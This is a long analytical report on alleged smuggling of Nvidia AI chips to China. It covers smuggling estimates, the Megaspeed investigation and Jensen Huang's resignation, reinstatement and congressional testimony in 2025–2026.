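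In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li and a fourth defendant named Chen. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the group allegedly used false paperwork and fake contracts to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Epoch AI counts 400 A100s in that case. The following month, the Justice Department announced that Alan Hao Hsu of Texas and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty to smuggling. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, believes that 1,776 of Hao Global's H100s reached China.

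In February 2025, prosecutors in Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that the media linked to Nvidia's chips. The server transactions totaled $390 million.

### Estimates of the total

Court cases cover only the smuggling that someone noticed. CNAS (2023) guessed that hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year. Later estimates are far higher, and most are given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power as a mixture of chips.

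| Estimate | Period | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | to the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, trade data | 2024 and 2025 | $3 billion of chips, through Malaysia only | none given |

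CNAS started from news reports of individual deals and estimated how many front companies there were and how much each bought. It then ran a simulation thousands of times, with different plausible values for each unknown, to see how widely the totals varied. The result depends heavily on journalists' interviews with dealers, who may exaggerate their stock to attract customers. CNAS calls its data on the online listings patchy and probably unreliable.

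Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first started with the chips in court cases and press investigations, about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced that figure for allegations that might be false and raised it for undetected smuggling, which gave a central estimate of 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave 700,000. The combined estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the AI computing power in China. It is also somewhat more than the computing power of all the Nvidia chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026, since an H200 does arithmetic no faster than an H100.

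The main weakness of Epoch AI's estimate is its allowance for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of the diverted chips, a rate it bases partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. It accepts that the true share could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent, which would put the real total between 1.25 and 10 times the number found.

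Most of the 282,000 also comes from two cases, with about 141,000 from Super Micro and another 111,000 from Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Neither case has gone to trial. The Megaspeed figure is based on chips that Nvidia's staff did not find in the company's data centres, which is weaker evidence of smuggling than finding chips in China. Epoch AI therefore includes simulations in which Megaspeed diverted nothing.

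The three central estimates also support one another less than they seem to, because the ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria built on CNAS's estimate for 2024 and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about dealers. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, the error affects all three.

The newest estimate is based on customs records. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that in September 2026 the group compared China's records of server imports from Malaysia with Malaysia's records of server exports to China. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion and Malaysia only $0.6 billion. Smugglers could produce this gap by lying to Malaysian customs and telling the truth to Chinese customs, which has no reason to enforce American law. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as different ways of recording goods in transit, and not every server contains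 a restricted chip. At Lui's price of about $280,000 for an eight-chip server, a gap of about $3 billion would represent roughly 85,000 chips. That is less than a fifth of the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's central estimate, so the rest would have to come through other routes.

The exact number of smuggled chips is therefore unknown, but it is unlikely to be trivial. Even the $510 million of servers in the three-week period of the Super Micro case would hold well over 10,000 chips at any likely price.

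### Why Nvidia loses sight of its chips

Server makers such as Super Micro find their own customers, and a distributor, cloud company or leasing firm that buys a server can resell it. Nvidia knows which server maker bought a chip, but nobody has to tell it when the finished server is sold or resold. Chips also do not routinely transmit their location, which is why some in Congress want location checks.

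That leaves paperwork and visits, and Nvidia does inspect some sites. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to visit to check that the equipment was properly installed, according to a report quoted by Epoch AI. Epoch AI still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Nvidia has repeatedly said that it cannot see diversion after its products leave authorised channels, according to *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026). The Super Micro charges give this claim some support, because the defendants allegedly deceived a compliance team that was much closer to the buyer than Nvidia was. However, American officials have reportedly pointed to gaps in Nvidia's checks on customers, according to *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026). Even if Nvidia cannot track every server, it can question large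 orders from little-known buyers.

### What BIS can check

BIS can ask companies for their records, put a buyer on the Entity List, and send officers to check whether goods are where they should be. It can also send a seller an "is informed" letter, which formally tells the company that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Sending a letter is quicker than writing a new rule, but BIS has to suspect the customer first.

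The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has had little money to investigate chip smuggling. Its entire 2025 budget, which covered controls on all sensitive products, was $191 million. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about $55 million of that was for enforcement, and that smugglers had made some $140 million in profit from just three reported deals. The enforcement budget had shrunk after inflation, even though BIS had taken on new controls against Russia and China since 2022. The White House asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget to $313 million for 2026.

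More officers would help, but an inspector sees only what is in the warehouse that day, and a convincing dummy can pass as genuine unless someone switches it on. BIS also has no running record of who owns each chip. CNAS proposed requiring companies to notify BIS whenever they export, re-export or transfer a chip, and believed BIS could do this without a new law.

Enforcement also depends heavily on other governments. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, said that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips and that he had formed a task force to tighten the rules (Fortune, 2025). If Epoch AI has read the customs figures correctly, Malaysia had been failing to detect most of the servers that left for China.

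The administration adopted new rules against smuggling on 19 November, with the licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, nonetheless asked after Huang's 1 December House interview why it had not adopted any. The requirement lets BIS examine many sales to those countries before the chips leave, which it could not do when Company-1 and EarthMade were placing their orders. BIS will still have to judge whether the buyer named on the application is the one that will use the chips.

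## Megaspeed, the Singapore customer under investigation

Megaspeed International rents out computing power from servers that contain Nvidia chips. Its registered office is in Singapore, and it imported the servers into Malaysia and Indonesia. Within three years of its founding in 2023, it had become Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, and American officials were investigating whether it had broken export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and faces no charges.

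### Origins and purchases

Megaspeed began as 7Road International, the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese games company with state-backed investors. According to Thairath Online, the parent company split it off five months after the first American chip controls and sold it to a British Virgin Islands company owned by Megaspeed's founder. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, identifies the founder as Alice Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang.

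Bloomberg also reports that Megaspeed won Nvidia's approval within four days of its creation. That is little time to look into a company that had just left a Chinese group, though the approval may have been a routine step before any large order. In his House interview, Jensen Huang could not recall or did not know what checks Nvidia had made on Megaspeed or Alice Huang, according to the Republican majority's summary.

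Reporters visited the company's Singapore office in October 2025. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* describes two employees there on a weekday, while The Straits Times saw no sign of activity. At the sole director's home address, a relative told The Straits Times that the director did not live there and was probably in China. Two people is very few for a business that was spending billions of dollars, although a cloud company with its machines in other countries does not need a busy head office.

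The New York Times investigation put Megaspeed's purchases at $2 billion. According to World Trade Scanner's *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, a summary of that investigation, most of the chips came through the American subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the United States had sanctioned for aiding China's military. Bloomberg later used Malaysian and Indonesian customs records to estimate that Megaspeed had imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. More than half were Blackwells, which no one could legally send to China without a licence.

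### The investigations

The fullest official account is the US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), published on 17 November, a week after the affair became front-page news. Commerce opened its investigation in 2024, when its monitoring for chip diversion detected suspicious activity. In June 2025, BIS agents inspected Megaspeed in person with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation. Megaspeed says Alice Huang left the company in August 2025.

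The investigation became public through press reports in October 2025. In December, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported far more chips than seemed to be running in its known data centres. Cryptopolitan's *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025) relays that report and sets out American investigators' two questions: whether Megaspeed had moved chips into China, and whether it was really a Chinese company registered in Singapore. If it was a Chinese company, there could be a violation even if every chip stayed in Malaysia, because a licence is required for buyers with a Chinese headquarters or parent.

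Nvidia also inspected Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI counts 111,000 H100-equivalents as missing from them. That would be roughly half of everything Megaspeed imported if just over half of its chips were as powerful as the B200 and the rest matched the H100. Huang told the Senate that Megaspeed had not wanted Nvidia to look at some of the chips. Nvidia still says it has found no proof of smuggling. Both statements can be true, since chips missing from one building may be in another.

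Singapore has also been investigating Megaspeed. It asked Washington for help in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), a dated record of official statements and press reports. In its rule of 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that it might impose import restrictions or new licence requirements if a government tolerated evasion. Five days later Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, promised that the investigation would continue, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026). Malaysia has also stepped up its investigations of Nvidia chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*.

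Wong was responding to BIS's decision on 23 November to put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The companies now need a licence for any item under the American export regulations, with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) quotes the stated reason, a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion. BIS made no finding that any diversion had happened, though some news reports have treated the listing as an accusation that Megaspeed sent chips to China.

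### What Washington told Nvidia

Jensen Huang's defence is that Nvidia did not know. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate committee, "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." He added that the government had never given him a defensive briefing about Alice Huang. Such briefings warn people that a foreign intelligence service may be targeting them.

Huang testified that he first heard in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told lawmakers that an American authority he did not name had asked for records related to Megaspeed in late 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Counsel Details 2024 U.S. Records Request on Megaspeed* (2026). In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its "direct or indirect" sales to Megaspeed. The word "indirect"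 mattered because Megaspeed had bought most of its chips from a server maker, and those sales might not appear under Megaspeed's name in Nvidia's books.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list, the internal list of customers it refuses to supply, in June 2025. This was soon after the May request but months after the one in late 2024. Nvidia began shipping Blackwell chips in quantity only around the end of 2024, and Blackwells made up more than half of Megaspeed's imports, so the company probably kept receiving large numbers of Nvidia chips after officials had started asking about it.

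However, a request for records does not order a company to stop selling. The formal warning would have been an "is informed" letter from BIS. An Nvidia spokesperson told the Financial Times that Megaspeed was neither the subject of such a letter nor on the Entity List when Nvidia blocked it, and called the block voluntary. Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, wants to check this, and within hours of the House interview he wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick. Gioino reports that he told the department to preserve its records on Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro, and asked for a list of every "is informed" letter since 1 January 2025. That list would omit any letter from 2024, when the investigation began.

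If no letter exists, that would help Huang and hurt Lutnick, because Commerce would have suspected a major buyer for months without telling Nvidia to stop selling to it. Meeks, the House Democrat, has asked why the administration did not share its national security concerns with Nvidia. But the absence of a letter would not by itself clear Nvidia, because the export regulations define knowledge broadly enough that a seller can have it without a government warning.

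Huang could not tell the House committees whether Nvidia stopped selling because its staff could not find the chips or because its lawyers were only being careful after the May request. In the first case, Nvidia would have had its own reason to suspect diversion, and the next question would be when its staff first noticed. In the second, the block would be weak evidence of what Nvidia believed.

It is also unclear how much the no-sell listing covered. Only three of the seven companies that BIS blacklisted in November have "Megaspeed" in their names. The others are MSFusion, Speedmatrix, Swiftdata and Apex Enterprise Solutions. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was learning from the press about "affiliates" that may have worked with Megaspeed, which suggests Nvidia did not have a full list of them when it imposed the block.

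### The claim that Commerce held its investigators back

On 9 November 2026, *The New York Times* reported, citing unnamed officials, that Nvidia had tried to reach the investigators through the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. The officials said that Nvidia's general counsel emailed BIS staff about the Megaspeed case in August 2025 and wrote that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. The staff declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them within hours to handle the case "strictly by the book". Later that year Commerce paused its work and the case moved to the Justice Department.

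The evidence that an Nvidia lawyer's intervention caused Commerce to pause its Megaspeed investigation is thin, though many readers will have drawn that conclusion from *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026), which put the two events side by side. According to the same unnamed sources, Commerce paused because the Justice Department asked it to, and prosecutors often want other agencies to stand aside while they build a criminal case. Company lawyers also routinely contact investigators. It would be unusual for a political appointee to invite the contact, but Kessler's reply to his staff, if the sources describe it correctly, seems more like an attempt to keep his distance. A Commerce spokesperson said that the department had been "aggressively enforcing its rules".

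A better-supported complaint is that Commerce took too long to blacklist Megaspeed. Seventeen months passed between the inspection in Singapore and the Entity List rule. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent blamed Lutnick for the delay and told reporters "Commerce has the pen". Trump defended Lutnick but said "he might have delayed it". Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington state, has also challenged the department's handling of the matter, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Justice Department Leads Criminal Probe Into Megaspeed Chip Sales* (2026).

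Agents had already interviewed Megaspeed's chief executive in June 2025, so the delay in listing the company was very unlikely to be an attempt to avoid alerting a suspect, which is sometimes why agencies wait. The delay may have done limited damage because Nvidia had stopped selling to the company by then, but Nvidia's private list did not bind other suppliers.

### The Blackwell hardware in Shanghai

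In late November 2026 Bloomberg found from loan papers that a Shanghai data centre with ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed had Nvidia's Blackwell chips. According to the report, carried by The Business Times as *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a firm called Shanghai Shuoyao borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from a local bank and offered equipment at the site, the Yangtze River Delta Project, as security. The papers gave the serial number of a GB300 NVL72, a type of machine that Jensen Huang had once claimed was too big to smuggle. It is a cabinet about two metres tall that weighs more than 1,500 kilograms and holds 72 Blackwell chips.

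A second firm, Shanghai Kezhan, had described a Blackwell server at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing company owned by a Shanghai government agency.

These filings are good evidence that Blackwell hardware reached China. A borrower could invent a machine to get a loan, but Bloomberg traced the cabinet to Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The filings are much weaker evidence against Megaspeed. Megaspeed had bought mainly through Inspur's American subsidiary, and Shuoyao calls its dealings with Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

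The dates are also hard to reconcile with Megaspeed's involvement. Server makers delivered the first GB300 cabinets in July 2025, a month after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. If Megaspeed helped get this one to Shanghai, it found a way around the no-sell list. Otherwise someone else supplied it, and the site's connection with Alice Huang has little to do with how the cabinet got there.

### Where the chips may have gone

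Megaspeed may have moved chips to China, kept them abroad and rented them to Chinese companies, or run an ordinary cloud business. With 136,000 chips, it could have done some of each.

The case that Megaspeed's chips were diverted to China rests mostly on gaps in what outsiders have seen. Megaspeed imported more chips than anyone has seen running, and it reportedly kept Nvidia's staff away from some of them. Diversion would explain both, but so would data centres that outsiders did not know about, servers still in storage, or promises of privacy to customers. The Super Micro prosecution has evidence of shipping arrangements and dummy servers, as well as a guilty plea. Nothing comparable has become public about Megaspeed, although the Justice Department may well hold evidence it has not released.

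Remote use by Chinese companies is easier to believe, because it was profitable and, until the November 2026 rule, generally legal. Nvidia argued that such rentals helped keep the world's AI on American technology. Apex Enterprise Solutions, one of the companies BIS blacklisted with Megaspeed, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. BIS has not said that Apex rented Megaspeed's machines, but a large Chinese cloud company would be an obvious customer for them. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal avenue to defend itself.

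Rentals would explain why Megaspeed wanted so many chips, and they need not have broken any rule. But if investigators show that people in China controlled Megaspeed after 7Road sold it, its suppliers needed licences for the chips themselves, whoever was using them. Megaspeed's origins and absent director make possible Chinese control worth investigating, but having a Chinese founder or director does not mean a company is headquartered in China.

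The argument that Megaspeed's business is wholly lawful relies on the company's own statements and the lack of charges after two years of investigation. Megaspeed says no verifiable evidence supports the reports about it. On 12 November 2026, it said it had cooperated with the American inspections and hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

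A full count of the chips in the racks could settle most of this, because every Nvidia chip has a serial number that inspectors could check against the sales records. The inspectors would have to rule out dummies like those in the Super Micro case, and they would need access to the chips that Nvidia did not get to see. Megaspeed is paying for the work, so a result in its favor would persuade few people in Washington unless BIS or the Singaporean police could repeat the count.

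## Huang's removal, his return and the questioning by the House

In June 2026 Huang declined an invitation to discuss export controls before the Senate Banking Committee. By the time he appeared there on 3 December, he had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive, returned 11 days later, and answered questions under oath in the House for about 11 hours.

### The invitation he declined

Warren (2026) wrote to Huang on 4 June, asking him to testify a week later at a public hearing on artificial intelligence. He would have had five minutes to set out Nvidia's views on export controls and its business in China before senators questioned him. Huang declined. A week is short notice for the head of a company that size, and Warren, as the committee's senior Democrat, had no power on her own to compel him to testify.

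Warren replied on 8 June that Huang had found time for a "$1 million-a-head dinner" at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, and a trip to meet Xi. According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA President & CEO Jensen Huang’s Declination to Testify* (2026), her staff asked Nvidia for other dates when he could speak in public.

In July Huang had a private dinner with Republican senators instead. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on NVIDIA CEO’s Private Dinner with Republican Senators* (2026), Warren asked whether he had been lobbying senators to kill bipartisan bills that would keep advanced chips from China's military. She offered no evidence of what he told the senators at the dinner. In December 2025, when he met privately with Senate Republicans, she had accused him of lobbying against the GAIN AI Act, a bill to make chipmakers serve American buyers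 before Chinese ones.

### What officials suspect about Alice Huang

Jensen Huang might have continued to avoid a public hearing if not for a series of press reports about Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive. The earliest seems to be a late October article in *The New York Times*, which reported that US intelligence officials believed she was a spy for Beijing, according to *This billionaire CEO just admitted to cheating on his wife* (Delaney, 2026). By 8 November, the Republican leaders of three House committees had asked Jensen Huang to explain his dealings with her (TechSpot, *US officials say a Chinese businesswoman close to Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, 2026).

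The published evidence that she was a spy is limited. Later in November the *Times* reported that, according to US intelligence reports, she had been in contact from early 2025 to mid-2026 with an officer of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. ChinaTechNews.com's *Alice Huang was in touch with Chinese spy agency while romancing Jensen* (2026) repeats that report. The government has not released the intelligence, and contact with an officer does not show that she was working for the ministry. A Chinese citizen with a large foreign business may have such contact without seeking it. But Chinese law requires citizens to cooperate with the intelligence services, which is partly why American officials worry about such contact.

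The FBI assesses that US intelligence does not show her to be an officer or asset of Chinese intelligence, while some other US officials see the contact as a sign that she was cooperating. *Jensen Huang faces Congress after Trump 'made the deal' to restore him* (Occhino, 2026) takes both views from a Reuters report of 25 November. Both sides seem to accept that the contact took place and to differ over what it means.

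Nobody has shown publicly that Alice Huang obtained company secrets from Jensen Huang or changed Nvidia's policy. He argued for selling chips to China, but Nvidia had an obvious commercial reason to want those sales, regardless of whom he knew.

China denies the allegations. Alice Huang had not appeared in public since 8 November, according to ChinaTechNews.com's story, which came out two weeks later.

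Nvidia's directors might have learned some of this sooner. Occhino reports that six months before the scandal, the short seller Culper Research had drawn attention to Nvidia's exposure to Megaspeed and Alice Huang. Companies tend to dismiss short sellers' reports because short sellers profit when a share price falls, but Culper had named both the customer and the person.

### The resignation and the return

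On Sunday 8 November, Huang sent staff an apology for being unfaithful to his wife, which Nvidia published as *A Message to Our Company*. The board opened an independent investigation the same day. Nvidia cited "recent reporting" that Huang had been the target of a foreign intelligence effort, wording that left open whether the reporting was right. Two days later, the independent directors hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan, and his law firm, Wachtell Lipton, to run the investigation.

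Huang left on 12 November. Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director with immediate effect. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, took over as interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, a former head of the software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

News reports have used stronger words. PBS News' *Nvidia board unanimously reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO and chairman* (2026) describes him as "ousted". Formally, he resigned. It is quite possible that the directors told him to go, since he left at once and the company had no permanent successor ready, but neither he nor the board has said so in public. (The PBS headline is also wrong about the chairmanship, which Jones kept.)

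Days before Huang's return, Jones said the board "does not intend" to bring him back (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). On 23 November, after President Trump publicly called for his return, the directors voted unanimously to restore him to all three positions.

Nvidia gave two reasons for the decision. After several meetings with Huang, the board was satisfied with his candour and ability to lead. It had also received "input from senior levels of the United States government", which made it confident that he posed no national security risk.

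The first reason rested largely on the board's conversations with Huang, because Kim's investigation was unfinished. The board said the investigation would be completed and that Huang would cooperate. If it finds that he misled the directors, they will have to decide again about a chief executive they have already called candid. The second reason depends on who in the government gave the advice. The FBI's view of Alice Huang would have supported it, unlike the view of the officials who disagreed with the FBI.

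The board had a strong financial reason to act quickly. Nvidia's shares rose more than 30 per cent on the day Huang's return was announced, adding nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. Investors plainly thought his benefit to Nvidia outweighed any risk he posed, but they were judging its future profits and had no access to the intelligence. In Congress, Warren called the decision reckless, and John Cornyn, a Texas Republican, questioned the claim that Huang's return posed no security risk.

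Nvidia also changed how it oversees exports. In mid-November the board set up a National Security and Export Control Oversight Committee of independent directors, and when Huang returned, the company said it was looking for a chief compliance officer. That person will report to a committee of the board, so an executive who wants to stop a doubtful sale will be able to raise it without going through the chief executive.

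*Nvidia's Jensen Huang apologises to staff* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that within two days of his return, Huang acknowledged to staff that his affairs had broken the company's code of conduct. It adds that news reports had also alleged relationships with two employees. Such relationships would raise a concern for the board about his authority over subordinates, separate from the question of espionage.

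Note: I haven't verified this article or the events it describes. Both need checking before the paragraph is used.

### The House interview

On 1 December four members of the House questioned Huang behind closed doors. They were Brian Mast and Gregory Meeks, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar and Ro Khanna, their counterparts on the select committee on China.

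The House Intelligence Committee was due to take part, but its Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, withdrew it. His spokesperson said this was "to allow for the best use of the limited time". LaForge (2026) reports in *Nvidia's $25 million ballroom gift and chips in China* that Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, warned that the withdrawal might delay getting to the truth. None of the four questioners represented the panel that oversees the intelligence agencies, although much of the case against Alice Huang rests on those agencies' reports.

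In his prepared opening statement, Huang said he believed that Nvidia had obeyed the law, had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and had no reason to think Megaspeed had diverted any. He said he did not believe he had ever given Alice Huang confidential information. Gioino reports that, according to Meeks, Huang had accepted under oath by the evening that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

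Republicans Mast and Moolenaar focused on Huang, while Meeks, a Democrat, focused on the administration and asked why it had not carefully vetted and rejected applications to sell H200s to China. Each had a political reason for his emphasis, since a Republican administration had approved the sales.

Republicans published their version within hours in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026). It lists basic facts about Megaspeed that Huang did not know or could not recall, including how many chips it had bought, how much revenue it had brought in and whether it had subsidiaries. He remembered thinking the company had "good operations". He also said Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, was responsible for export compliance, customer checks and dealings with government.

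The two chairmen released a redacted transcript on 4 December, the day after the Senate hearing. It is 253 pages long, according to Miller's *House panels release Jensen Huang transcript* (2026). The chairmen counted 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know" in the transcript, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026), which together come to about one a page, or one every two and a half minutes.

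The count is less damning than it sounds, because a questioner can raise it by repeating a question, and lawyers tell witnesses not to guess under oath. Few chief executives could recall how much revenue came from one customer. But the committee says Huang had 27 days to prepare, and everyone knew he would have to discuss that customer, Megaspeed. The Wall Street Journal's *Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang’s Marathon Interview With Lawmakers* (2026), which has no stake in the dispute between the parties, also called him largely evasive.

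Huang said he had been in "sporadic" communication with Alice Huang from late 2023 until a few months before the interview, a period that covers her reported contact with the Chinese officer. In their first summary, the Republicans wrote that at least once in China she had unmonitored access to his phone and computer, which held confidential business information. In a release three days later, they made the weaker claim that she "could have had access". Giving someone an opportunity to look at a device is a serious security lapse, but it is not evidence that anyone copied anything from it.

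Huang did not recall whether he currently held a US security clearance, though he had held one at various times. He also could not recall whether he had told the government about his affairs, which the Republicans say the terms of a clearance required. He said he did not know Kang Wei, Alice Huang's business partner, whom she had introduced as her husband. Khanna had wanted to ask whether Kang was building data centres for the Chinese government with Nvidia's chips, but Huang's answer left him little to pursue.

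Huang also testified that he routinely deletes his messages. Those messages might have supplied what he could not recall. Deleting messages is lawful unless a person has a duty to keep them, for instance because he knows of an investigation. Investigators will want to know whether Huang deleted anything about Megaspeed after Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025.

Huang was less guarded about policy, saying it would be good for America to sell Blackwell chips to China, which the rules still forbid. He told the committees that he was not aware of the Chinese military using Nvidia's chips and would defer to the government on such matters. Mast and Moolenaar called this "willful blindness" to his role in national security, using the phrase to criticize his general attitude and not in its legal sense.

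### What Nvidia's lawyer told the committees

Teter testified to the same four members for nine hours on 2 December. Mast said afterwards that Teter had "absolutely" contradicted Huang, according to *Nvidia lawyer 'absolutely' contradicted Jensen Huang* (Paoletto, 2026). But Mast believed that Teter had not known about the affair.

Huang and Teter contradicted each other most clearly about Nvidia's decision in 2025 to stop selling to Megaspeed. Huang told the committees that he "didn't know until later, quite a bit later, in fact". Teter said he had told Huang "right away": "I told him that we should do it, and he accepted it." Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away' about Megaspeed* (2026), published after the chairmen released Teter's transcript on 7 December, quotes both men.

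These accounts are hard to reconcile, because in Teter's Huang approved the block and in the other he learned of it long afterwards. Huang may have forgotten, which would fit the rest of his testimony, and a false statement is perjury only if the witness knows it is false. An email or a note of the conversation could settle who is right. If Teter is right, Huang knew in 2025 that his own lawyer thought Megaspeed was too risky to supply.

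The date of the block is also in doubt. Nvidia has said publicly that it stopped sales in June 2025, but Teter testified that he ordered the block in October 2025, according to the Republican summary, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways from NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). Nvidia may have acted in two steps, such as an early hold and a later formal order, or one of the months may be wrong.

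The four months matter because the press first reported the investigation into Megaspeed in October, so a block that month would look like a response to bad publicity. An October block would also mean that Megaspeed could still have been buying from Nvidia in July 2025, when server makers delivered the first GB300 cabinets, the type that later appeared in Shanghai loan papers.

Whenever it began, Nvidia's block on Megaspeed may not have stopped most of the company's chip purchases. Teter indicated that Nvidia might not have told the server makers that supply its products to customers in Southeast Asia about the block. Megaspeed had bought most of its chips through one of those server makers, Inspur's American subsidiary. Teter said that Nvidia had also blocked Speedmatrix, which the Republicans describe as a Megaspeed subsidiary, and that since November it had blocked other companies linked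 to Alice Huang.

Teter also described under oath how Nvidia had approached the officials investigating Megaspeed, which the public had known about only from unnamed sources. He said that in 2025 he learned from an email that Jensen Huang and two senior sales executives, Jay Puri and Raymond Teh, had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer. They had discussed the Singapore government's investigation of her. Teter understood that Nvidia's executives wanted him to "find out what's going on".

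He spoke to Alice Huang and the lawyer, probably within days, and then to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, about what he called a "strange issue". Kessler sent him to the enforcement staff, who replied that sharing information about a continuing investigation would be "highly unusual".

Company lawyers routinely make approaches like this, but this one is awkward because of who wanted the information. When members asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to contact the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility". Teter had "personal feelings" about Huang's reinstatement, partly because he believed Huang had withheld information from him.

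The testimony is damaging because Teter still works for Huang and gains nothing obvious by it. But he formed this suspicion after learning of the affair, and it does not establish what Huang intended. The disputed date also matters. If Nvidia was still selling to Megaspeed that summer, it had a commercial reason to ask about the investigation. If it had already stopped in June, that reason is weaker and a favour seems somewhat more likely.

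Alice Huang later sought a job at Nvidia. According to the Republican summary, she approached a group of employees in May 2026, while Jensen Huang was in Beijing, and asked to work on government affairs in China. In Meeks's account of the same testimony, she asked Jensen Huang himself. She did not get the job. By the time she asked, BIS agents had interviewed her, Nvidia had blocked her former company, and, if the intelligence reports are right, she was in touch with a Chinese intelligence officer. The job would have put her close to Nvidia's dealings with Beijing.

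Teter's evidence on the licensed H200 sales has received less attention than the affair but may matter more for policy. He said that around early 2026 Kessler sent him proposed security conditions for the sales. To help Kessler, Teter showed them to Chinese buyers, including Alibaba and ByteDance, and combined their edits into a single position. At Kessler's request, he then presented that position on a call with several American agencies.

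The Republicans say in their heading that Chinese military companies "helped write" the conditions. That goes too far unless BIS adopted the companies' edits, which is unclear. Regulators often ask whether a rule is workable, and conditions that no buyer would accept would have blocked the sales. Still, these conditions were supposed to stop the buyers from misusing the chips, and Nvidia, which stood to earn money from the sales, was speaking for the buyers in the government's own discussions.

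Another answer suggests how Nvidia thought about diversion. Teter said that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips are fewer than one GB300 cabinet holds, and if a customer has tens of thousands, poor record-keeping could cause an inspector to miss that many. But 50 chips are also worth well over a million dollars, and smugglers who move goods in small lots would stay within such an allowance.

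The other answer concerned Maginfra and New Matrix, which Mast suspects are fronts for smugglers. Teter confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use the two firms as go-betweens for H200 sales, and he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The licences excluded military users, so a chip that moved from an approved buyer to an unapproved one could defeat their purpose. Teter's doubt would be reasonable if the only aim were to keep chips out of China.

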